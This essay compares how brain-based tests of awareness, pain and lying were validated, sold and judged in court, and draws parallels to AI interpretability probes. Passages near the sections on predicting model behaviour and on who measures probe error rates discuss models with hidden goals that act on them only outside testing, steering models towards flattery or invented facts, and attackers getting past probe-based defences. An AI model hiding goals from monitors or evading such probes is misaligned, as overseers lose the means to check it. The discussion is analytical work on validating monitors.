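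Sixteen of the 104 patients (15 per cent) showed one, at a median of four days after the injury. Eight of the 16 could follow commands before they left hospital, compared with 23 of the other 88. The table shows how many of the 100 patients with reported outcomes could, a year later, manage on their own for at least eight hours a day.

| | Independent after a year | Not independent, or dead |
|---|---|---|
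| EEG response to commands | 7 | 9 |
| No EEG response | 12 | 72 |

The EEG had detected a response in 7 of the 19 patients who became independent (37 per cent) and in 9 of the 81 who did not (11 per cent). A positive result therefore multiplied the odds of a good recovery by about 3.3. A negative result changed the outlook much less, since 19 per cent of all 100 patients became independent and 14 per cent of those with no EEG response still did. A negative result was therefore a poor reason for a family to give up hope of the patient living fairly independently.

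Recovery is also only an indirect check on awareness. A less damaged brain might be more likely both to produce an EEG response and to heal, even if the patient was unaware during the recording. The cause of the injury may also explain part of the result. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that responses were more common after bleeding or trauma than after loss of oxygen, and that the study was too small to determine how well the EEG predicted recovery within each group. Only 16 patients had a positive EEG result, so the estimate is imprecise, with an odds ratio of 4.6 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 17.1. In an even smaller study of severe head injuries, early fMRI and EEG responses did not predict outcomes at six months for the group as a whole.

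Researchers in these studies also have to keep the results from the doctors treating the patients. If doctors withdraw life support more readily from patients with no EEG response, those patients will do worse, and the test will look more accurate than it is. Police who interrogate only the suspects who fail a polygraph create the same problem.

### Aware patients who fail

The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled results from 353 adults tested at six centres between 2006 and 2023. "Cognitive motor dissociation" means responding to commands in the brain but not in visible behaviour. The staff who examined patients at the bedside did not know the fMRI or EEG results, and software scored the brain recordings.

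| Condition at the bedside | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20 per cent) |
| Minimally conscious, no visible response to commands | 101 | 32 (32 per cent) |
| Minimally conscious, follows commands or speaks intelligibly | 77 | 26 (34 per cent) |
| Recovered beyond the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49 per cent) |

The first two rows show that 60 of 241 apparently unresponsive patients (25 per cent) passed the test, which is the newsworthy result. The last two rows matter more for judging the test. Of 112 patients who could visibly follow commands or speak, only 43 (38 per cent) passed, so the test missed 62 per cent of people known to have the ability it looks for. Even among healthy volunteers, the pass rate ranged from 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the centre. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the task may be harder than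 squeezing a hand because it demands concentration for minutes at a time. The centres had also set up their analyses to avoid false positives, even though this meant missing more patients.

The estimate of how many unresponsive patients can follow commands depends on the test's false positive rate, which nobody has measured in such patients. If the rate is zero and the test detects 38 per cent of patients who can follow commands, whether or not they can move, then about 65 per cent of the unresponsive patients could follow commands, although only 25 per cent passed. If the test instead wrongly passes 25 per cent of patients who cannot follow commands, the same result could arise even if none of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow them. A rate that high is unlikely, because the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons and the task requires a long, specific response. It would still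 be worth checking by analysing recordings of patients at rest as if they had been given instructions, as Eklund's team did with resting volunteers.

Another reason for caution is that the share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another. The centres used different tasks and admitted different patients, so this range does not measure their error rates, but a family would want to know why results differed so much between hospitals. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was also barely better than chance, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Patients' awareness fluctuates from hour to hour, which would explain some of the disagreement, and the two methods may be measuring different abilities.

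Of the patients who had both tests, 46 per cent passed, compared with 18 per cent of those who had only fMRI and 13 per cent of those who had only EEG. A second test gives an aware patient another chance to pass, but it also raises the chance of a false positive in an unaware patient. The Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) explains that the study can't show how common covert awareness is in general, because many families had heard about the research and volunteered a relative.

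### What doctors may conclude from a negative scan

A patient who fails the test may still be aware, so it would be reckless to treat a negative result as proof that they are not. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient can follow commands. If the test catches 38 per cent of such patients and never gives a false positive, a negative result should lower that probability only to 38 per cent.

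Guidelines account for this in different ways. The 2018 US guideline lets doctors use functional imaging or EEG when repeated bedside examinations leave the diagnosis in doubt. In 2020, the European Academy of Neurology recommended going by the highest level of consciousness that any method reveals, so a scan that finds no awareness does not override signs of it seen at the bedside. Britain's Royal College of Physicians was more cautious that year, holding that these techniques need more study before they enter routine practice, according to a summary by Bodien and colleagues.

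The Harvard Gazette noted in 2024 that no professional guideline specified how to assess patients for cognitive motor dissociation, and that most centres could not do it at all. Specialists have been trying to reach more agreement, and *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, November 2025) reports a Delphi study, which surveys experts over several rounds to find where they agree.

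The European rule is sensible because a false negative can do much more harm than a false positive. A false positive may harm a family by giving them false hope and prolonging treatment, but a false negative may lead doctors to stop treating someone who can hear them discuss it. The balance is roughly reversed when an employer or a court uses a brain scan to accuse someone of lying, so the same rule cannot be used there.

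### Pain and amyloid

Pain is harder to check than covert awareness, because there may be no later event that settles whether someone was in pain. In the laboratory, Wager and colleagues (2013) applied heat to volunteers' skin and derived a pattern of weights across the brain, much like a linear probe, that gave a high score when the heat was painful. Across four experiments with 114 people, the pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with true positive and true negative rates above 90 per cent, and its score fell when volunteers received a strong painkiller.

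It did less well at telling physical pain from the distress of looking at a photograph of a former partner after a break-up, with a true positive rate of 85 per cent and a true negative rate of 73 per cent. Courts and insurers usually have to decide about chronic pain, such as years of back pain, where nobody controls the stimulus. If the patient reports severe pain and the scan shows nothing, the scan may be wrong or the patient may be exaggerating, and there is no third measurement to settle which.

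A task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain advised against using brain imaging to support or dispute a person's claim of chronic pain (Davis and colleagues, 2017). It supported further research into using imaging to understand and treat pain, which does not require overruling the patient.

Amyloid scans can be checked against an examination of the brain after death. Amyloid plaques are clumps of protein that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. A doctor injects a radioactive tracer that sticks to the plaques, and a PET (positron emission tomography) scanner shows where it has collected. To validate one tracer, Clark and colleagues scanned people near the end of life and later examined their brains. Among 59 people who died within two years of the scan, it detected 36 of the 39 cases with substantial plaques and gave no false positives in the 20 people without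 them. With only 20 such people, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, but comparing scans with brain tissue is about as direct a test as possible.

The autopsies confirmed that plaques were present, though, not what state of mind the patients had been in. Many older people with plaques have normal memory, so a positive scan does not by itself show that someone has dementia. Similarly, developers of AI probes can confirm exactly what a model's activations are, but knowing the activations does not establish what the model believes.

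### Predicting and changing what a model does

AI researchers have no equivalent of an autopsy to confirm what a model believes, but they can check whether a reading of its activations predicts what it does next, as Claassen's team did with patients. They can also alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the reading implies.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues did both in *Persona Vectors* (2025), with two small open-weight models. They collected replies from a model prompted to show a trait, such as flattering the user or inventing facts, and from the same model prompted to avoid it. They subtracted the average activations for the second set of replies from those for the first to get a direction for the trait. When they pushed the model's activations in that direction as it wrote, its replies showed more of the trait, as graded by another language model.

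They then took a reading along the same direction at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It correlated strongly (0.75 to 0.83) with how much of the trait appeared in the reply. But most of that correlation came from differences between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type. Anyone who had read the prompts could have made much of the same prediction. A stricter test is whether a reading predicts behaviour better than the visible text does, just as an EEG is useful only if it adds something to the bedside examination.

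The intervention shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model was using that direction beforehand. In the AuditBench experiments, for example, pushing models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have. Hu and colleagues recommend removing the signal as well, which gives better evidence if the behaviour stops while the model's other abilities remain intact.

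Both checks work best for behaviour that happens often. A developer can then compare thousands of readings with thousands of replies and get a far more precise answer than is possible with 16 patients. But a model with a hidden goal might act on it only in circumstances that never arise during testing, which leaves no outcome to compare with the reading. If a probe finds no sign of the goal, that result, like a negative scan, means little until researchers know how often the probe detects such a goal in models that have one.

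## Companies that sold brain-based lie detection before it was validated

Most companies that sold brain-based lie detection started selling it before they had results from real cases. They advertised accuracy rates from small experiments, often their own, and offered the tests to police, intelligence agencies and people accused of crimes.

### Brain Fingerprinting

In 1991 Lawrence Farwell and his doctoral adviser, Emanuel Donchin, published a concealed information test based on the P300. Farwell later called his version Brain Fingerprinting, and in the mid-1990s he left academia to start a company based on it, according to ABA Journal's *True Lies*.

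The CIA gave Farwell about $1 million for research between 1991 and 1993, then asked a panel of independent researchers to check his methods. They found the technique interesting but could not judge whether it was valid, because Farwell considered the algorithm proprietary and would not disclose it. The FBI asked for details of all his tests and got much the same answer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this in its review *Investigative Techniques* (2001).

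Farwell told GAO's auditors that his research trials had been 100 per cent accurate. GAO did not test the method. Officials at the CIA, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department said they did not expect to use it, mainly because they wanted to screen employees, which a concealed information test cannot do. Two FBI agents who had done research with Farwell were more hopeful, but only one thought the test was ready for criminal cases. That agent then retired and became Farwell's business associate.

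Farwell's company also advertised a success in court. In 2000, Farwell tested Terry Harrington, whom an Iowa jury had convicted of murder in 1978, and concluded that Harrington's brain held no record of the crime. A judge ruled that this evidence would probably not have changed the verdict. Iowa's Supreme Court later reversed the conviction for unrelated reasons, but the company suggested on its website that the test had contributed. The psychologist Peter Rosenfeld, who develops P300 tests himself, called the website's claims "exaggerated and sometimes misleading" in *Brain Fingerprinting: A Critical Analysis*.

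By 2009 Farwell was claiming about 97 per cent accuracy. He said he had run more than 200 tests, of which six were indeterminate and the rest correct. In a 2012 review, he claimed 100 per cent accuracy for a similar number of cases. The figures are compatible because the second excludes indeterminate results, as some firearms studies do.

The larger problem was that other scientists could examine little of this evidence. The review listed 13 studies with 205 participants. *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, which Donchin co-wrote, found that only two peer-reviewed articles, with 30 participants between them, supported it. Most of the other studies were conference abstracts, and the review counted some people more than once. Donchin and his co-authors said Farwell should feel obliged to retract the review.

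The two articles reported no errors, but they contained only 23 definite verdicts on people who lacked the information. Even if those verdicts were independent, the false positive rate could still be as high as 12 per cent.

Farwell replied in *Brain fingerprinting: let's focus on the science* that methods meeting his 20 scientific standards had always produced error rates below 1 per cent, and that other laboratories had done worse because they used different methods. Procedure can affect accuracy, but Farwell had written the standards himself, and his critics pointed out that his own 1991 experiments failed at least three of them. A developer who defines a method by his own list of standards can dismiss almost any bad result by saying that the study used a different method.

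Farwell also co-wrote later studies of his method. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reported 76 tests without an error. *Brain fingerprinting classification concealed information test detects US Navy military medical information* (Farwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2014) tested the method on military medical experts, and Farwell listed his own company as his affiliation.

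No properly independent test appeared until *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting* (Afzali, Seren-Grace and colleagues, 2022). The researchers leased the equipment from Farwell's company, took his training and followed his 20 standards. They tested students on events in their own or another student's life, and parolees on crimes that they or another parolee had confessed to. The person running each test did not know which participants had the information.

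| Result | 31 students | 17 parolees |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged to have the information | 9 | 2 |
| Correctly judged not to have it | 18 | 6 |
| Wrongly judged to have it | 1 | 1 |
| Indeterminate | 0 | 3 |
| Excluded or unable to finish | 3 | 5 |

Of the 26 people without the information who received a definite verdict, the test wrongly implicated two, or 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 25). Fewer than half of the parolees received a correct verdict. Afzali and colleagues still think the method has considerable potential, but they do not think it is as accurate as Farwell had claimed. Their results are respectable for a new test, and if Farwell had published similar figures in 2001, agencies would have understood much better what he was offering.

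### Cephos and No Lie MRI

Steven Laken founded Cephos in Massachusetts in 2004, and Joel Huizenga founded No Lie MRI in San Diego. Both companies sold lie detection by fMRI. Before sales began, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, warned that two companies were already marketing such services to the Pentagon, the CIA and local police. Farah and colleagues write that sellers also promoted the scans for choosing employees and protecting personal reputations.

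There was little evidence for the method at the time. In *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, Stanford law professor Greely counted at least 12 peer-reviewed articles from eight laboratories by March 2007. Only three of the articles covered attempts to identify lies in individuals, and laboratories had rarely repeated each other's work. Greely judged the method "interesting but not proven".

Cephos nevertheless described its service as "scientifically validated" and said it had presented fMRI evidence in court. Laken knew of only one such case, in South Carolina, and it is unclear what the court did with the evidence. When Cephos offered its scans of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of healthcare fraud, Laken first told the court that studies had found accuracy rates of 86 to 97 per cent. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), he conceded under cross-examination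 that accuracy had fallen to 71 per cent in the sabotage experiment. Even that figure overstated the accuracy, since only 58 per cent of the experiment's verdicts about the sabotage itself were correct. He also acknowledged "a huge false positive problem". The courts excluded the scans.

No Lie MRI's best-known case was a child-protection hearing in San Diego in 2009. The defence withdrew the scans as scientists' opposition grew, though Huizenga said the withdrawal had nothing to do with their validity. He told the ABA Journal that nothing before fMRI had been able to tell scientifically and accurately whether somebody was lying. He also argued that fMRI was far more accurate than eyewitness identifications, which courts routinely admit. He had no error rates from real cases to support that comparison, and the frequent mistakes eyewitnesses make are a reason to treat their identifications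 more carefully.

In *Can A Brain Scan Tell If You're Lying?* (Keeffe, 2017), Greely said judges had rejected fMRI lie detection every time someone had offered it as evidence. He thought there was about an even chance that the technology would become very usable within 10 to 20 years.

### EyeDetect

Later sellers turned to cheaper measurements. The Utah company Converus sells EyeDetect, which measures how much a person's pupils widen during an interview. Like many of the brain-scan studies, it relies on mental effort as a sign of lying, and it has the same weakness. Police in Salt Lake City and Columbus, Georgia, have used it to screen job applicants.

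Converus cited studies with up to 150 people in which EyeDetect was about 85 per cent accurate. Charles Honts, a psychologist on the company's advisory board, said the data came mostly from one laboratory and that he did not use the test himself. He told MIT Technology Review he would be reluctant to use it in the field until other researchers had replicated the results (*Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse*, 2020). Discern Science claimed similar accuracy for a kiosk that analyses faces and voices, also without independent replication.

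### Why buyers could not tell

These companies took an accuracy figure obtained under favourable conditions, such as a volunteer denying the theft of a ring, and advertised it to people in very different situations. They may not have been dishonest, because a developer who has seen a method work in the laboratory can easily believe in it. But the developer often also chose the test cases, ran the experiment and decided which failures counted. With Brain Fingerprinting, examiners must also choose which details of the crime to present. Donchin warned GAO that an innocent suspect might respond to a photograph of someone at the scene just because that person looked like a relative.

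Unfavourable results could also stay private. Cephos paid for Semrau's scans, the prosecution did not know about them, and the Sixth Circuit noted that he risked nothing because his side would never have released a failed test. A pass is weaker evidence if the person can retake the test and hide the failures. If a test wrongly passes 20 per cent of liars and its errors are independent, a liar who can take it three times and show only the best result will pass 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). Companies can also choose which results to release. Silent Talker, which sells software that looks for lies in facial movements, told MIT Technology Review that some of its experiments were commercial and confidential.

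Customers rarely discover a lie detector's mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of job applicants lie about something important. If an employer hired by tossing a coin, about 95 per cent of its new staff would still have been honest. An employer who relies on a useless lie detector will get the same result and may credit the detector. The employer will never learn which of the people it rejected were telling the truth, so the company that sold the detector may only hear from satisfied customers.

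### Laws about use and approval before sale

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from making applicants or staff take lie detector tests, or from using the results. It exempts governments, some security contractors and a few other employers. It also lets employers use polygraphs, but no other kind of lie detector, in some investigations of theft or similar losses. No Lie MRI argued that the Act did not cover fMRI. Greely calls this argument frivolous because the legal definition of a lie detector is broad.

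This law protects many workers, but it does not require anyone to find out whether a test works. It bans private employers from using lie detectors and exempts government agencies, regardless of how accurate the detector is. About half the states license polygraph examiners, and a few of their laws may rule out fMRI tests by accident, because they allow only licensed examiners and have no licence for scanner operators.

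Greely and Illes (2007) proposed treating brain-based lie detectors like new drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find safe and effective before companies can sell them. Research could continue in the meantime. Greely reasons that an ineffective lie detector has harms and no benefits. This is slightly overstated, because people sometimes confess when they wrongly believe a machine can detect lies, but producing confessions would be a poor reason to approve a device as accurate.

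The proposal does not specify how accurate a detector would have to be or who would pay for the trials. The right threshold probably depends on the use, so regulators could approve a detector for one use at a time, as they approve drugs for particular diseases.

The European Union's AI Act instead classes AI polygraphs and similar tools used by police or border authorities as high-risk, but does not ban them outright. The EU had earlier funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tried technology derived from Silent Talker on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. Once the high-risk rules apply, developers of such tools will have to document their accuracy and manage their risks. But the Act generally lets these developers carry out the required assessment themselves, so documentation may improve without anyone independently measuring the tools' error rates.

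Sellers can reasonably object that if a detector must be validated on real suspects before anyone may use it on them, it can never qualify. Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the fear of prison, and as Greely told Keeffe, researchers cannot arrest people to study real lies. Farwell defended his habit of publicising results before peer review by telling Neurotech Reports that he had a duty to use his discoveries to help people. If a test really could clear innocent prisoners, waiting ten years for better studies would keep some of them in prison longer.

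But selling a test does not by itself produce useful field data. Someone has to record every result, including the unfavorable ones, and then find out independently who was lying. Paying customers have little reason to do either. The New Zealand study tested parolees on real crimes without affecting anyone's sentence, which suggests that researchers can get closer to real cases without a commercial market. Kraft and Giordano mention a proposal by Langleben and the law professor Jane Moriarty for publicly funded research to validate fMRI lie detection. Public funding would address the sellers' objection better than an exemption would, because small companies may be unable to afford large trials and have a stake in the results.

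### Who measures the error rates of AI probes

AI developers can also design, run and report the tests of their own methods for reading a model's internals. Google DeepMind's own researchers chose the test prompts for the probes that inform Gemini's defences against cyberattacks, and they measured and published the error rates. Outsiders can send Gemini a prompt and see whether it refuses, but they can't read the activations or the probe's score, so they can't separate the probe's mistakes from those of other safeguards. The researchers did report that persistent attackers could still get past the probes, which is more candid than anything in Farwell's advertising.

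Outsiders have examined probes for open-weight models more thoroughly. Because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released their code in 2025, Cooney's team could find the faulty threshold and correct the detection rate. The CIA's panel could not have found such a mistake in Farwell's algorithm. Von Klinski's team then found that the probe Cooney's team had built failed to distinguish disobedience from dishonesty. Developers acting in good faith could miss either fault simply because they had not thought to look for it.

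Open code helps less if the model is closed. A developer that says its probes found no deception in a new model is much like a defendant who privately arranged a lie detector test. The developer chose the questions, and it could have tried several probes, layers and thresholds before reporting the most reassuring result. An outside evaluator could prevent this by fixing the probe and threshold beforehand, keeping the test cases secret and publishing every score. The evaluator would need access to the model's activations, which only the developer can provide.

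## What courts have ruled on polygraphs and brain evidence

In court, lawyers can question the sellers of a lie detector under oath, and opposing experts can challenge their figures. A ruling records which arguments persuaded a judge under one jurisdiction's rules. It does not measure how accurate the test is. Judges don't run their own experiments and depend largely on the experts the parties bring. Appeal rulings can reveal even less about the science, because federal appeal courts consider only whether the trial judge's decision on expert evidence was reasonable (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012, *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*).

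Two courts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In 2003 a New Mexico trial judge heard seven days of testimony about polygraphs and found them too unreliable to admit. A year later, in *Lee v. Martinez* (Minzner, 2004), the state's supreme court reviewed his findings and unanimously held that polygraphs were reliable enough to admit. The court called the National Research Council's review, which had rejected polygraph screening of federal employees, immensely helpful.

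### From *Frye* to *Scheffer*

The first important American ruling came from a murder trial in Washington, DC. James Frye's lawyers wanted the jury to hear from a scientist who had measured Frye's systolic blood pressure while questioning him. The test rested on the theory that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. An honest person's blood pressure might start high from fear of the examination but would then fall, while a liar's would rise as the questions approached the lie. The trial judge refused to admit the result and rejected an offer to repeat the test in front of the jury.

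The appeal court agreed with the trial judge. Van Orsdel's opinion in *Frye v. The United States* (1923) held that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert can testify about its results. The court found that the blood pressure test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

This standard saves judges from assessing experiments themselves, but whether a method passes depends on whom they count as the field. A judge who asked only people who gave blood pressure tests for a living would probably have found plenty of acceptance. The standard also doesn't distinguish between a method that scientists have studied and rejected and one they have barely looked at.

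For about fifty years, virtually all American courts excluded lie detector results unconditionally, according to Gershman's *Lie Detection* (1998). In 1993, the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling replaced the general acceptance test in federal courts with a more flexible inquiry into reliability. Some jurisdictions still use the older test (*Frye's Backstory*, 2014).

The Supreme Court first ruled on the admissibility of polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer* (Thomas, 1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman, was working as an informant on drug investigations. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and, before the result came back, took a polygraph test. The Air Force examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he must have taken it without knowing and wanted to use the polygraph result to support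 this. But a military rule banned all polygraph evidence, even if both sides agreed to it.

Eight of the Court's nine justices held that the ban on polygraph evidence did not violate Scheffer's constitutional right to present a defence. They agreed that there was no consensus that polygraphs were reliable, and they also agreed that Scheffer had still been able to give the court his own account. The ruling allows a blanket ban but does not require one.

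Only four justices accepted Thomas's further argument that polygraph evidence threatens the jury's role, which is to decide for itself whether witnesses are honest. They reasoned that a polygraph examiner, unlike a fingerprint expert, doesn't tell jurors something they could not have worked out, but just adds another opinion about a witness's honesty. Jurors may give that opinion too much weight because it sounds scientific. The four justices also worried that trials would turn into disputes about the examiner's questions and competence.

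Justice Kennedy and three others voted to uphold the ban, though they doubted it was wise and thought this argument insulted jurors. Justice Stevens, who dissented, also rejected the argument, so a majority of the Court was against it. People who cite *Scheffer* for the principle that machines must not judge credibility are citing a minority view.

Stevens also disagreed with Thomas about reliability. He cited many studies that found the polygraph 85 to 90 per cent accurate and noted that even its critics' studies found it 70 per cent accurate. He argued that courts admit eyewitnesses and handwriting experts, and that the polygraph had compared well with both in an experiment with 80 volunteers. The researchers divided the volunteers into 20 groups of four, and one person in each group committed a mock crime by delivering an envelope and signing a receipt. Different experts, and a doorkeeper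 who had seen the culprit, then tried to identify that person.

| Method | Groups solved, leaving out inconclusive results | Groups solved, out of all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 100 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Polygraph | 95 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Handwriting | 94 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Eyewitness | 64 per cent | 35 per cent |

The comparison is less favourable to Scheffer than it looks, because an examiner who tests one airman has nobody to compare him with. Each group contained exactly one culprit, so the examiner could pick whoever reacted most, and guessing would have solved a quarter of the groups.

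Stevens had a better argument about the direction of the errors. Studies had repeatedly found that polygraphs are more likely to fail honest people than to pass liars, so a pass should be more trustworthy than a fail. How much more depends on the study. In the Vancouver police files, examiners were right about 98 per cent of guilty suspects and roughly half of innocent ones, so a pass would multiply the odds of innocence by about 25. At the looser threshold in the National Research Council's screening example, it would multiply them by only 4.2. The Vancouver figure is probably too high because it comes from cases that confessions had confirmed. Even at the lower figure, a pass is useful evidence, and Scheffer could not have hidden a failed test because the Air Force ran it.

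Kennedy and Stevens also thought it inconsistent for the government to call polygraphs unreliable in court while using them to make security decisions. The Defense Department conducted more than 400,000 of these tests between 1981 and 1997. Thomas replied in a footnote that screening employees has less severe consequences than convicting someone (reprinted in the American Polygraph Association's journal, 1998). That is usually true, but a failed test is also weaker evidence in screening, because so few of the people tested are guilty.

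### Exclusion, agreement and New Mexico's open rule

*Scheffer* left each jurisdiction free to set its own rule on polygraph evidence. Most states had blanket bans at the time. Among the federal appeals courts, the Fifth and Ninth Circuits had dropped their bans and left the decision to trial judges, while the Fourth had recently reaffirmed its own. In 2012 Langleben and Moriarty reported that most courts still excluded polygraph results unless both sides had agreed to admit them.

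Many courts accept such an agreement, called a stipulation. Gershman explains that the parties must settle matters such as who the examiner will be, what questions will be asked and what they will use the result for. Courts typically want this in writing. Agreeing before the test prevents either party from hiding an unwelcome result, as Semrau's side could have done, but it does not make the test more accurate.

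Courts may also hear about a polygraph test for reasons other than its result. For example, a prosecutor may need to mention the test to show that a confession was voluntary. Statements a defendant makes during the test are generally admissible.

New Mexico is the main exception to courts' general hostility toward polygraph evidence. In 1975 *State v. Dorsey* overruled some of the state's earlier decisions on such evidence, and since 1983 the state has had a rule setting out when judges may admit it. *Lee v. Martinez* upheld that rule for comparison-question tests. Trial judges can still exclude a particular result if, for instance, it would confuse the jury, but not simply because they distrust polygraphs.

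*Rule 11-707* of the New Mexico Rules of Evidence, as amended to November 2024, requires a polygraph examiner to have a licence and five years' experience or equivalent training. The examiner must ask at least two relevant questions, take at least three charts, score them numerically by an accepted method, and record the whole session, including the pre-test interview. A party that wants to use the result must normally notify the other side at least 30 days before trial, hand over the charts and recording, and list every other polygraph test the witness took on the matter. The judge may then order a second test by the other side. If the witness refuses, the first result becomes inadmissible.

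These conditions address undisclosed failed tests and friendly examiners better than a general demand for reliability would. But they regulate how examiners conduct the test without setting a maximum error rate, so a licensed examiner can follow every step and still wrongly conclude that an honest witness is lying.

The conditions also do not cover a polygraph used to get a confession. In *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens* (Yohalem, 2025), a child-abuse case, the state's appeals court held that prosecutors could use what the defendant said when police questioned him after a polygraph test. They did not have to produce the recording or data from the test, because they were not offering its result. That reading fits the rule's purpose, but a defendant in Higazy's position would need the recording to show how the examiner had drawn out a false confession.

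### Brain-based lie detection in court

Iowa's Supreme Court reversed Terry Harrington's murder conviction in *Harrington v. State* (2003) because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect. It mentioned Farwell's testimony about his Brain Fingerprinting test only in a footnote. According to Langleben and Moriarty, the court neither relied on the testimony nor commented on whether the trial court should have admitted it.

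An early ruling on fMRI lie detection came in *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), an employment discrimination suit in New York. The plaintiff wanted Steven Laken of Cephos to testify that a scan supported her main witness's honesty. The judge excluded the testimony without holding a hearing on the science. He thought jurors should decide whom to believe, and he found from the published literature that scientists did not generally accept the method. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

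A federal court in Tennessee excluded Laken's scans of Semrau a few weeks later, after a much fuller hearing. In 2012 a Maryland judge excluded scans by No Lie MRI from the murder trial of Gary Smith, a former soldier who said his roommate had shot himself. The judge found that the method lacked general acceptance, which Maryland's version of the *Frye* test required at the time.

These three courts agreed, but they considered much the same small set of laboratory studies, and the scans came from only two companies, so their rulings are not independent tests of fMRI. If those studies were misleading, in either direction, all three rulings would share the mistake.

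Langleben and Moriarty think there is a case for admitting such evidence in future. Jurors are poor judges of honesty, and researchers had tested fMRI lie detection in more controlled experiments than handwriting comparison or some other methods that courts routinely admit. They suggest that an expert could report the method's error rates instead of declaring a witness truthful. Langleben had an interest in the method's success, since he pioneered it and his university had applied for a patent on it. Reporting error rates would still improve on how Cephos presented its results. But the only known rates come from volunteers, and Langleben and Moriarty agree that nobody knows the rate for real defendants, so giving jurors the laboratory figure could mislead them.

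In Rakoff's experience as a judge, the most common lies in court are omissions, in which each statement is true but the witness conceals something that changes its meaning. He also objects that a scan detecting only false statements would miss these lies, however low its error rate, and that a witness who passed it might seem more trustworthy.

A 2011 French law banned commercial use of brain imaging but let court experts use it as evidence, although none of the neuroscientists consulted during drafting had encouraged this. In 2021, parliament stopped allowing court experts to use functional imaging.

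### Compulsory tests in India

India's courts went further than American ones in using brain tests against defendants. In 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic, relying partly on a test called the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature. Sharma sat silently wearing EEG electrodes while she listened to statements about the crime, some in the first person, including one about buying arsenic. The test's developers claimed that their software could distinguish the memory of doing something from knowledge of it.

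A concealed information test is meant to show only that a person recognises a detail, which is a weaker claim. Sharma had presumably heard the accusations against her before the test, so her conviction depended partly on whether the software could distinguish a memory of the crime from a memory of being accused of it.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court barred the compulsory use of polygraphs, brain-activity tests, and narco-analysis, in which an interrogator questions someone under the influence of a sedative. The judges had doubts about the tests' reliability, but they based the ban mainly on the constitutional right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. Suspects cannot choose how their brains respond to a question, so a forced test takes away their choice between speaking and staying silent.

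The judges excluded the results even when a suspect had volunteered, because a volunteer cannot consciously control the responses either. Prosecutors may, however, use facts that investigators discover with the help of a voluntary test, such as the location of a weapon, which is evidence whether or not the test was accurate.

In *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), the Supreme Court applied these limits to narco-analysis. It set aside the order of a lower court that, while hearing a bail application, had accepted a police plan to use the technique on all the accused. It added that the report of a voluntary test cannot be the sole basis for a conviction, and that defendants have no absolute right to be tested. They may ask for a test when presenting their own evidence, and a judge must then consider whether their consent is free and the safeguards are adequate.

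### Scans offered to explain a defendant

Courts have been more willing to admit brain scans that concern a defendant's mental condition. In *People v. Weinstein* (1992), a New York judge considered scans of Herbert Weinstein, who had strangled his wife and thrown her body from their apartment window. The scans showed a large cyst pressing on his brain and reduced activity nearby. The judge allowed psychiatrists to use the scans to explain their opinion that Weinstein was not criminally responsible, but not to say that such cysts or reduced activity directly cause violence, because scientists did not generally accept that. Weinstein then pleaded guilty to manslaughter, so no jury considered the scans.

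The ruling distinguishes what a scan can establish from what a lawyer wants to infer from it. A scan can show a cyst, and surgeons can confirm it, but it is much harder to determine how the cyst affected the man's self-control during a quarrel. A lie detection scan offers no finding as easy to confirm as the cyst, because its only use is to support an inference about honesty.

The rules are looser still when a jury has convicted someone and must choose between prison and death. The US Constitution entitles a defendant facing execution to present any relevant aspect of his character, record or crime as a reason for mercy, and the ordinary federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Langleben and Moriarty report that courts often admit brain scans at this stage without strict proof that they are reliable.

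There are good reasons for the difference. At trial, the jury must decide whether the defendant did what the prosecution alleges, and weak evidence can lead it to the wrong answer. At sentencing, jurors decide how much blame he deserves, and they may consider a damaged brain, a violent childhood or anything else that bears on it. If a court wrongly excludes evidence of a real reason for mercy, the defendant may be executed. This supports a low standard for evidence offered by the defence, but not for a scan a prosecutor offers to show that someone will always be dangerous.

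Brian Dugan, who had pleaded guilty to murdering a child, offered fMRI evidence at his sentencing in Illinois in 2009. His expert testified that Dugan was a psychopath and that this impaired his ability to control his impulse to kill. The judge let the expert discuss the scans and use diagrams of the brain but did not let the jury see the scans. The jury sentenced Dugan to death. A signed verdict form found later suggested that jurors might first have intended a life sentence, but Illinois abolished the death penalty before an appeal court could resolve the matter.

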